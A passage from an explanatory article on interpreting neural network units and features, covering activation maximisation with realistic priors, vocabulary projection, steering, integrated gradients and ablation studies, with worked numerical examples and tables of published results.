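The new method uses a realistic prior instead and produces a range of typical images rather than a single peak. Let p be the distribution of natural images. The method looks for the distribution q that differs least from p, by a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while reaching a chosen average activation. The solution is

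q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where β sets the strength of the preference for high activations and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1 and only four possible images, the calculation might look like this:

| Image | p | Activation s | p · exp(s) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sky | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.426 |
| Dog in the distance | 0.09 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.315 |
| Close-up of fur | 0.01 | 4 | 0.546 | 0.259 |
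| Checkerboard static | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The average activation rises from 0.22 to about 1.66, and fur becomes much more common. The static never appears, although it activates the unit most, because p assigns it zero probability. In practice, a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, replaces p. The gradient of the unit's activation steers each step of generating the picture.

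The researchers applied the method to 100 features of a DINOv3 vision model and compared it with MACO at similar levels of activation. Four people and two AI models, blind to the method, rated how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared concept on a scale from 1 to 4. The average human rating was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO, and the AI models also rated the new method higher.

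These ratings show that the pictures are clearer, but the raters did not have to predict how a feature would respond to a new photograph. The confidence ratings for DINOv2 are a reason not to treat clarity as understanding. The study also left top-activating photographs out of the rating task, although they had done at least as well as synthetic images in the earlier human experiments.

A realistic prior can also bring back the problem that synthesis was meant to solve. Suppose 90 per cent of photographs of dogs include a tennis ball, and a unit responds to dogs and ignores balls. The factor exp(βs) is the same whether or not a dog has a ball, so 90 per cent of the dogs in q will have one too. The pictures will accurately represent the photographs that excite the unit, but they will not show that the ball is irrelevant.

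In another of the study's experiments, the researchers steered the diffusion model using both a feature's activation and a score for how well the picture matched a fixed piece of text. Across four pictures, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the text score rose from about 4 to 41, and the content of the pictures changed completely. Very different pictures can therefore produce similar activations, and the text determined what these pictures showed.

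A more natural-looking image explains a unit more accurately only if the unit responds to the natural details. The researchers acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that affect the model. Leaving out those patterns is reasonable when explaining responses to photographs, but would be a mistake when looking for everything that can excite a unit, including the static in an adversarial example.

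### A face region in a model of the brain

Bladon and Bent avoided this kind of prior by using no generator when they applied activation maximisation to TRIBE v2, which predicts brain activity from the features of a video network. They adjusted a grey image at low resolution, with a mild penalty on its overall strength, to maximise predicted activity in one brain region minus the average elsewhere.

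One target was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. All five searches from different starting points produced facial features, such as eyes, noses and jaw outlines. The search had no face prior to draw on, so this is good evidence that the model associates the region with faces. The predicted activity was much less like the response to a real face:

| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
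|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The response to the optimised image is about four times the response to the photograph, but this ratio is rough because it depends on a single photograph and on where the scale puts zero. If the response to noise is treated as zero, the ratio is about 3.6. These figures are the model's predictions, and nobody measured a brain's response to the optimised image.

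The photograph looks more like a face, so resemblance to a face cannot explain the difference. Bladon and Bent suggest that the search found patterns that excite the model's face-related features more than any natural face would. When they allowed colour, the predicted activity was almost the same, at 0.343, but the picture had fine coloured texture over the face, to which they attribute part of the activity. The texture's contribution could not be identified from the activity value alone, and the image with the highest activity was not always the clearest face.

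Bladon and Bent knew from decades of neuroscience what to expect, at least for faces. Their searches for images that excite a model of the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, produced parallel straight lines that did not look like places. Buildings contain many straight lines, so the images may show part of what excites the modelled region in photographs. But someone who had only those images would probably have called the region a line detector.

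## What an active unit does to the output

Suppose a neuron in a language model is most active on sentences about business deals. Its activity might make the word "profit" more likely to come next, make it less likely, or hardly affect it. Researchers have three main ways to find out. They can work out which words the neuron's outgoing weights make more likely, force the neuron to be active and observe the output, or calculate how much the neuron contributes to an output score on a particular input. These methods rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

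### Keys and values

About two thirds of a transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each neuron in these layers as a pair of vectors. The key k contains the neuron's incoming weights and determines when it is active. The value v contains its outgoing weights. If x is the current state of the residual stream, the neuron's activation is

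m = ReLU(x · k)

and the neuron adds the vector m·v to the stream. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors over all its neurons, plus a bias. Researchers still use this description, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. For ten neurons in each layer, they found the 25 pieces of text that activated the neuron most. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, so a label that named only one pattern would often be incomplete. In the first nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". Later layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as texts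 about television programmes.

To interpret the values, the researchers used the model's own output table, called the unembedding matrix. It contains one vector for each token, and the model calculates a token's logit by multiplying that vector with the final state of the residual stream. Vocabulary projection applies the same calculation to a unit's outgoing vector. Here is an example with three tokens and a value v = (2, 1), ignoring the step that normalises the stream:

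| Token | Vector in the output table | Projection of v |
|---|---|---|
| war | (1, 1) | 3 |
| deal | (1, −1) | 1 |
| peace | (−1, 1) | −1 |

With an activation of 1, the neuron directly adds 3 to the logit for "war" and 1 to the logit for "deal", and subtracts 1 from the logit for "peace". A different positive activation would change the amounts but not their order.

Later layers also read the vector from the stream and may respond to it, but the method assumes that the vector affects the logits only directly. If a later neuron responds by adding 4 to the logit for "deal", the first neuron's total effect on "deal" is 5, which is more than its effect on "war", but the projection would still put "war" first. The method also assumes that early and late layers represent words in the same way, an assumption that Geva and colleagues themselves call naive.

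"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" compared the top token of each neuron's value vector with the token that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, to a maximum of 3.5 per cent. The vocabulary has about 270,000 tokens, so a token chosen at random would match only 0.0004 per cent of the time. However, that baseline is too low, because common words such as "the" come next far more often than rare ones, so a value vector that favoured a common word would often match by luck.

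The test is also strict, since it counts only an exact match on a single text. Geva and colleagues therefore looked more closely at the 100 values with the most confident top token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token came next in at least one of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most. The share of texts that continued with the top token varied widely among these neurons. For one neuron, the top token was "part", and 92 per cent of its top texts continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". For another, the top token was "jail", which came next in only 4 per cent.

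In the upper layers, then, what activates a neuron is some guide to what it promotes. The lack of agreement in the lower layers is harder to interpret. Those neurons may do something other than predict the next word, or they may affect the prediction in a form that cannot be read using the output table. Vocabulary projection cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Even in the upper layers, one neuron rarely determines the prediction. On a typical text, between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the token ranked highest in the whole layer's output was not the top token of any single neuron in it.

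### Testing descriptions on both sides

Steering takes the later layers into account. Researchers set a unit's activation to a chosen value, whatever the input, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare the output with the normal one. They assume that this forced activity has an effect similar to that of the unit's ordinary activity.

Similar interventions had already cast doubt on labels based on top-activating examples. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied their two tests to OpenAI's descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 and found that the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts named in the descriptions. This is strong evidence against treating such descriptions as accounts of what the neurons are used for. It is weaker evidence that the neurons have no use, because a concept may depend on so many neurons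 that changing one makes little difference.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature whose preferred inputs differ from the words it promotes. Its top-activating examples include "a full out bidding war" and "only way Amazon wins this game", and a language model described it as relating to bidding and offers in a competitive context. But vocabulary projection shows that the feature promotes words for war in several languages. These findings would make sense together if the feature helps the model write "war" in discussions of business or society, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Working this out requires both the examples and the promoted words.

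They compared three sources of evidence for describing a feature:

- its top-activating examples;
- the 50 tokens with the highest projections and the 50 with the lowest;
- the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most when the researchers steered the feature on 32 random passages, a method called token change.

The researchers used GPT-4o mini to turn each kind of evidence into a description. But for top-activating examples, they mostly reused descriptions that other projects had published, after comparing a sample of them with their own.

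The study covered 4,160 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. It also included 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The features came from the residual stream and the feed-forward layers.

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Each sentence was assigned its highest activation, and the description passed if the first five had a higher average than the other five. If none of the ten sentences activated the feature, both averages were zero and the description failed, so a score can fall well below 50 per cent.

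For the output test, the researchers gave the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and let it continue each one for up to 25 tokens at four steering strengths, which produced 12 short texts. They did the same for two other features chosen at random. They then gave a language model the description and all three sets of texts, and asked it to pick the set that matched. Guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time.

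The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test:

| Source of description | Gemma-2, residual stream | Gemma-2, feed-forward | Llama-3.1, residual stream | Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
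| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, evidence combined | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The 95 per cent intervals extend about one to three points either side of each figure. Descriptions based on top-activating examples did better on the input test than the two output-based kinds in every column, but usually did worse on the output test. They scored 35.1 per cent for feed-forward features in Gemma-2, barely distinguishable from guessing, and 36.9 per cent for Llama's neurons. So these descriptions gave the judge almost no information about what steering would do.

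The residual stream of Llama-3.1 is an exception. There, descriptions from top-activating examples scored 71.8 per cent on the output test, well above vocabulary projection and level with token change. What activates those features seems to be a good guide to what they promote, although the descriptions had low input scores and so did not predict activation reliably.

Combining the evidence generally gave the best results. For both kinds of Gemma-2 feature, a description based on all the evidence beat each method used alone on both tests. For the neurons, however, vocabulary projection alone did slightly better than either combination on the output test. The best score on the neurons' input test, 89.8 per cent, came from a method that writes several descriptions from activating examples and keeps the one that best predicts the activations. That method scored only 39 per cent on the output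 test, so choosing a description for its accuracy about inputs did little to improve its account of the neuron's effect on the output.

The output test slightly favours token change, since both involve steering the same feature. Vocabulary projection lacks this advantage but still beat top-activating examples by about 7 points on Gemma-2's residual stream and 9 on Llama's neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy and that the descriptions depend on the wording of the language model's instructions. Both output-based methods describe a feature by listing tokens, which suits a feature that promotes "war" but not one that tracks a word's position.

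### How often the two sides match

The researchers compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features from Gemma-2. In 41 per cent of cases, the top-activating examples and the vocabulary projection led to similar descriptions. In 23 per cent, the projection gave a more general version of the same idea, such as birdwatching for a feature active on information about birds and wildlife. In another 23 per cent, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. In the remaining 13 per cent, the descriptions had no clear relation. One of these features was active on mentions of notable places and organisations, while its projection suggested self-reflection and purpose.

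These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the researchers included only descriptions that had passed both tests. Even so, for more than half of the features, a description of the inputs did not fully capture the feature's effect on the output.

A feature's effect on the output can also help researchers find inputs that activate it. Some sparse autoencoder features appear to be dead, meaning that no text in a large dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma-2 and used the tokens that each one promoted or suppressed to build about 1,600 prompts per feature. Of the features from the residual stream, 62 per cent activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1 per cent of those from the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by a single token.

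With 1,600 attempts, some successes may have been luck. But the result shows that a feature can lack top-activating examples because of the dataset rather than the feature itself. It also suggests that, for many features in the residual stream, the words a feature promotes are related to the words that activate it.

### Input features and output features

If a feature's activating examples describe its effect, they should help people choose features for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this with two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens with the highest vocabulary projection for a feature. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how far steering the feature raises the probability of tokens in the list. It is calculated as

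output score = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is that token's rank among all the model's predictions, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The researchers used a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", for this measurement.

In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse pattern. Features in between scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

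One feature in layer 8 of the 2B model was active on the word "primary", which was also the top word in its vocabulary projection. Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was 0.000005. Moderate steering did not make the model write about anything primary. Strong steering made it repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Its projection consisted of forms of "hair", and steering it at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

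The "primary" feature shows that a feature with a low output score can still be useful. Later layers evidently use its activity as information about the word just read, and "school" is a reasonable continuation. The output score misses this effect because it counts only tokens with a high projection. It is a good measure of whether a feature promotes its own words, but it doesn't capture everything the model does with the feature.

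Features with a high output score were generally better for steering. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts for each feature and counted the tokens from its list of 20. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and rose to 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The result is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. The average also rose within later layers alone, from about 0.8, so the score does more than separate early features from late ones.

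AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, is a more independent test. It rates the steered text for whether it includes a concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues used features from two layers of an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
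| Autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a twofold to threefold gain from selecting features, but this is relative to the published result. Relative to their own repeat of the experiment, selection improved the score by about 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. The comparison with other methods is also not entirely fair, because the selected features are only part of the original set. Selection still clearly helped, even though AxBench's features already had labels for the concepts being tested. A matching label is therefore not enough to identify a feature that will produce the desired concept.

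### Contribution on a particular input

Steering and vocabulary projection describe what a unit can do. Contribution describes what it does on one input, for one output score. The simplest version multiplies a unit's activation h by the gradient of the output score y:

contribution = h · ∂y/∂h

Suppose two units have activations h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4, and the score is y = 2h₁ − h₂ = 2. The gradients are 2 and −1, so h₁ contributes 6 and h₂ contributes −4. The second unit is more active, but it lowers the score.

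In this example the two contributions add up to the score, but nonlinear steps can break the match. Suppose instead that

y = ReLU(2h₁ − h₂ − 1)

With the same activations the score is 1. The gradients are still 2 and −1, so the contributions are still 6 and −4, which add up to 2. The gradient describes the effect of a very small change near the current activations. Multiplying it by the whole activation assumes that the effect stays the same down to zero.

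Integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, usually zero, to the actual activations. Halfway along the path the activations are 1.5 and 2, and the sum inside the ReLU is exactly 0. Below that point the ReLU blocks any effect, so the gradients are zero for half the path. For the other half they are 2 and −1. The averages are 1 and −0.5, which gives:

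| Measure | First unit | Second unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 4 | – |
| Activation times gradient | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The contributions from integrated gradients always add up to the change in the score between the baseline and the actual input. The method can also detect effects that activation times gradient misses. If a score rises with h₁ until h₁ reaches 1 and then stays level, the gradient at h₁ = 2 is zero, and so is activation times gradient. But the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2, so integrated gradients gives the unit a contribution of 1.

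A unit's contribution depends on the baseline, so researchers have to choose one that represents the alternative they are interested in. If h₁ is close to 3 on nearly every image, its contribution in the first example is 6 with a baseline of zero, although it does nothing to distinguish this image from others. With a baseline of 3, its contribution would be zero.

### Active channels that lower a score

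Melander and colleagues applied integrated gradients to ResNet-50 on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. For each image, they measured contributions to the highest logit, using ten steps along the path, and summed them over all positions in each channel.

They measured sparsity on a scale from 0, where every channel has the same value, to 1, where only one channel has a nonzero value. In every layer they examined, contributions were sparser than activations, and contributions became sparser in later layers. Many channels that respond to an image therefore have little effect on the network's top answer for it. A channel's preferred input may correctly describe what the channel responds to without helping to explain why the network classified a particular photograph as it did.

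The result shows that a high activation is a poor sign of a large effect, although some difference in sparsity is unsurprising. A contribution is an activation multiplied by an average gradient, so it can be small because either factor is small. Positive and negative contributions at different positions in a channel also cancel.

The ReLUs in ResNet-50 prevent activations from being negative, but contributions can have either sign. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones at other positions. This relationship weakened in later layers. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels may need to act in both directions to remove correlations between neighbouring parts of an image, as cells in the retina do. A picture of such a channel's preferred texture could not show when the channel counts for the answer and when it counts against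 it.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the contributions found groups of channels that act together. The activity of these groups followed ImageNet's categories more closely than that of groups found from activations, especially in intermediate layers. The autoencoder received no labels, but its input carried information about the category because each contribution was to the score of the network's chosen category. This makes the match with ImageNet's categories less impressive.

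Melander and colleagues also used contribution to map which parts of a photograph affect the output through a chosen group of channels. They followed the gradient from the output through those channels to the pixels, then multiplied it by the pixel values. For two groups associated with violins, the maps highlighted details such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other things. Unlike a feature visualisation, such a map depends on the layers after the channels as well as those before them. Each map applies only to one photograph and one output score, and there are few published examples.

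### Turning an intervention into an image

Researchers can also intervene to find out what a visual feature represents. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of sparse autoencoder features that are active on nearly the same parts of the same images. One feature might represent whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. As with the dogs and tennis balls, researchers cannot distinguish the two by looking at top-activating examples.

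Their method changes the activation of one feature in a vision transformer, then uses a separate network to turn the altered internal state back into an image. If z is the feature's activation in a patch of the image, w its direction and h the patch's original state, the new state is

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

Setting γ = 1 changes nothing, γ = 0 removes the feature's part of the state, and γ = 2 doubles it. Adding only the change, rather than the autoencoder's whole reconstruction, keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors from affecting the result. Comparing images for different values of γ may show a pattern becoming denser while its colour stays the same.

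To test whether such images help, the researchers gave them to GPT-5.6-Terra along with other evidence about a feature. The model then had to say which of two new, similar photographs activated the feature more. The benchmark used 1,000 features and five pairs of photographs for each. The table shows the accuracy for features of DINOv3, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
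|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Most activating images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Most activating images and interventions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Most and least activating images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The interventions improved accuracy by one or two points on the three collections with closely related categories. They lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 3.3 points without the least activating images and by 0.7 points with those images. For SigLIP 2, another vision model, the interventions improved accuracy slightly on all four collections. Adding the least activating images helped considerably more than adding interventions, which supports the recommendation in *What is Missing?* to examine both ends of a unit's range.

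This method intervenes on a feature, but it tests the input side, because GPT-5.6-Terra had to predict the feature's activation. The altered image shows how the image-making network renders a change in the feature. A classifier that uses the same vision model might not use the density of a pattern, even if the image-making network renders it accurately. Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary interventions have the opposite limitation, because a change in the predicted category shows that a feature matters but not which visual property it represents.

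They partly connect the two by looking at features of the summary token, which gathers information from all the patches and is closer to the model's predictions. To find the patch features that support a given summary feature, they multiply each patch feature's activation by the gradient of the summary feature with respect to that patch feature. This is activation times gradient again, with a hidden feature as the target instead of an output score. The summary feature's effect on a prediction would still need a separate measurement.

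### Is forced activity natural?

One objection to steering is that it may put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a unit's activation h never exceeds 3 on ordinary inputs, and a later unit computes ReLU(h − 5). Forcing h to 10 gives the later unit an activation of 5 and may change the output greatly, but the later unit is always inactive on ordinary inputs, so this effect never occurs there.

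Steering too strongly produces strange results. In the "hair" example, weak steering had no visible effect, moderate steering produced a coherent sentence about hair, and strong steering produced the word "hair" over and over. The coherent sentence is better evidence about the feature than the repetition, because the rest of the model was still working normally enough to write grammatical English. Researchers can reduce the problem by trying several strengths and giving most weight to results from the lowest ones that have an effect.

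Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose steering strengths that changed the model's predictions for the next token by a fixed amount. They also included texts produced by steering randomly chosen features, so a description could not pass just because steering made the text odd. These precautions are sensible, but fixing the size of the change in the output does not ensure that the internal state is normal. A feature with little influence may need an unnaturally high activation to produce the required change.

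The context may be unnatural too. The researchers held each feature at a fixed value on every token, after prompts unrelated to it. The feature for business and war is normally active in discussions of competition, along with many related features. When it is forced on after "I think", those other features are inactive. If later layers respond to the combination, steering the feature alone could understate its usual effect or produce a different one.

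Arad and colleagues calculated the output score with very strong steering, adding ten times the activation of the strongest feature on the prompt. The score still helped predict which features would produce better text at strengths chosen partly for coherence. The effects of an extreme intervention can therefore help predict those of a milder one, at least for features that promote particular words.

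Activation times gradient avoids the problem by using the activations an ordinary input produces. But it extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change to the effect of a large one. Integrated gradients avoids this extrapolation by using gradients at intermediate states, but those states may also be artificial. In the two-unit example, it evaluates the network at activations of 1.5 and 2, even if no real input produces that pair.

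When researchers set a hidden activation directly, they may create a combination of activations that no input could produce. Images from activation maximisation can also push a unit outside its usual range, but the network computes the resulting activations from an input. More careful steering would start with texts or images that already activate the unit and change its activation only within its range on similar inputs.

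## What removing units and tracing their connections shows

The simplest way to find out whether a network depends on a unit is to remove it. In an ablation experiment, researchers set a unit's activity to zero, or to its average, and measure how much worse the network performs. Suppose a unit in a scene classifier is selective for beds, meaning it is active on pictures of beds and little else. If the classifier makes more mistakes on bedrooms without the unit, its output depends on the unit. But this doesn't show how the classifier uses the unit, because removing it could cause mistakes whether it raises the score for "bedroom" or lowers the score for "living room".

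A unit's preferred input is evidence that the unit is selective. Several ablation studies tested whether selective units are the ones a network depends on, and the results at first seemed to conflict.

### Selectivity and the average loss

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a score for how strongly it favours one class:

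selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's highest average activation on any one class, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

They then set each unit to zero in turn, left the rest of the network unchanged, and measured how much the loss rose on test images. They did this in a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the others.

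Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network's performance. They added that methods that find optimal inputs for single units, such as activation maximisation, "may be misleading".

The CIFAR-10 figure is less striking than it looks, because selectivity rose with depth and removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones. Pooling the layers would therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. When the researchers examined the layers separately, they found no relationship in the later ones, and most of the negative correlation came from the early ones. The results give little evidence that selective units in later layers are harmful and none that they are especially important.

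Selectivity for a class also differs from selectivity for a feature. A CIFAR-10 unit that responded only to fur might have an average activation of 3 on cats, dogs, deer and horses, and 0 on the other six classes. Then μ_rest, the average over the nine classes other than the highest, is 1, and the score is only (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, although the unit is completely selective for fur. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results may not extend to it.

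Another of their experiments suggests why removing one unit often does so little. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and removed more and more units from each. The five networks that did best on new images withstood this better than the five that did worst. A network that works well may not depend heavily on any one unit. If so, a small effect doesn't show that the unit is useless.

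*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) also found a negative relationship between a unit's selectivity and its importance to performance. Deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting non-selective units lowered it. But the networks performed better with both kinds of unit than with only one, so the researchers did not conclude that selective units are useless.

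### Accuracy on one class at a time

Removing a unit can have a large effect on a few classes but little effect on the average loss over a whole test set. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured accuracy separately for each class in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They used AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

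One unit in the AlexNet trained on Places was selective for beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Each class makes up 1 in 365 of the test images, so a 23-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Removing a unit selective for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal in the three layers shown lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

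The largest of 365 changes is likely to be sizeable by chance, since each class had only 200 test images. But Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer, and this did less damage to the worst-affected classes than removing units did. The classes most affected by removing a unit also matched the unit's top-activating images, at least in the published examples.

Removing the more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class. Suppose a network has ten classes. Removing one unit lowers accuracy on a single class by 20 points, and removing another lowers it on every class by 3 points. The average losses are 2 and 3 points, so the first unit looks less important on average, even though removing it does far more damage to one class.

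This explains much of the apparent conflict, though less of it for CIFAR-10. That dataset has only ten classes, so a 23-point drop in accuracy on one of them would lower the average by 2.3 points, which is harder to miss. Morcos and colleagues also measured the loss rather than accuracy, and the loss can change when the network becomes less confident but gives the same answer.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether what a unit responds to predicts which class needs it most. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random weights and measured how well each unit's activity matched about 1,200 visual concepts. Using three of the networks, they trained a simple classifier to predict from these measurements which class would be worst affected by removing a unit. The classifier was right for 38.7 per cent of units in the other two networks. A random guess among 365 classes would be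 right about 0.3 per cent of the time, although always naming a class that is often the worst affected would do better.

So the features that excite a unit help predict which answers depend on it, but this classifier was still wrong for about three units in five, even though it had learned from the measured effects of removing hundreds of similar units. A person looking at a preferred input does not have those measurements.

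Training affects how much single units matter. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, which switched off a random half of the layer's units at each step. Removing any one unit afterwards lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class much less than it did without dropout. Far fewer units matched a readable concept, and the network's overall accuracy was 2 per cent lower. Information about each class had spread across the layer, so looking at any one unit's preferred input, or removing the unit, revealed less.

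### Ski resorts and generated trees

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked for the units that matter most for recognizing each kind of scene. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on the Places dataset. The four units that most harmed recognition of the class "ski resort" when removed one at a time were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

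The researchers then removed groups of units. They tested how well the network could distinguish ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50 per cent, and how often it named the right scene out of 365:

| Units removed | Ski resort or not (%) | Right scene out of 365 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
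| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Guessing | 50 | 0.27 |

Twenty units thus carried most of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, and removing them hardly affected its recognition of the other classes. The pattern held across the 365 classes, with an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent on a class after its 20 most important units were removed. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on the training images and measured the loss of accuracy on separate ones, so luck in choosing the units cannot explain this result.

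These results are strong evidence that the output depends on these units, but weaker evidence about what a preferred input can reveal, because the researchers started with the units that matter for recognizing ski resorts and then looked at what those units detect. Someone who starts with a preferred input has to reason in the opposite direction, from the snow a unit detects to what the network uses the unit for. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best match a concept tend to be important to many classes, so a good snow detector might have several uses, and a picture of snow would not show what they are.

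They also studied image generators. In one that draws outdoor scenes of churches, removing 20 units associated with trees erased more than half of the tree pixels. The generator drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden, and other objects stayed intact. Activating 20 door units could add a door to a building, with a shape and size that suited its position, but activating the same units in the sky produced no door.

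A generator's units become active before the picture exists, so a unit that is active where trees appear is not detecting them. The label "tree" already refers to what the network outputs, and removing the units tests whether they help cause the trees. The doors show that later layers also strongly affect the result, since the same activity can produce a door in one place and nothing in another.

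### Selective units and predictions of brain activity

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent experiment alongside the study by Morcos and colleagues as evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance to a task, but the two studies measured different things. The newer experiment, reported in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026), identified units selective for faces, bodies or scenes in 35 trained vision networks. None of 20 untrained networks met the same strict standard for all three categories, whereas Heap and colleagues found readable features in untrained language models.

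Dipani and Ratan Murty then used the networks' activations to predict brain responses in people looking at photographs. When they removed all the category-selective units, predictions for face, body and scene regions stayed almost as accurate. When they used only those units, predictions became much worse. Because the test measured how well the activations predict brain responses, the results do not show whether the networks need the units to recognise images. Unlike in an ordinary ablation, they also fitted a new prediction model after each removal, so the model could learn to use any remaining units that carried the same information.

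In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle tested recognition in networks trained without labels. Removing units selective for different categories caused different, separable losses in recognition. This agrees with the results for single classes, where selective units mattered to particular answers.

### Why ablation can mislead

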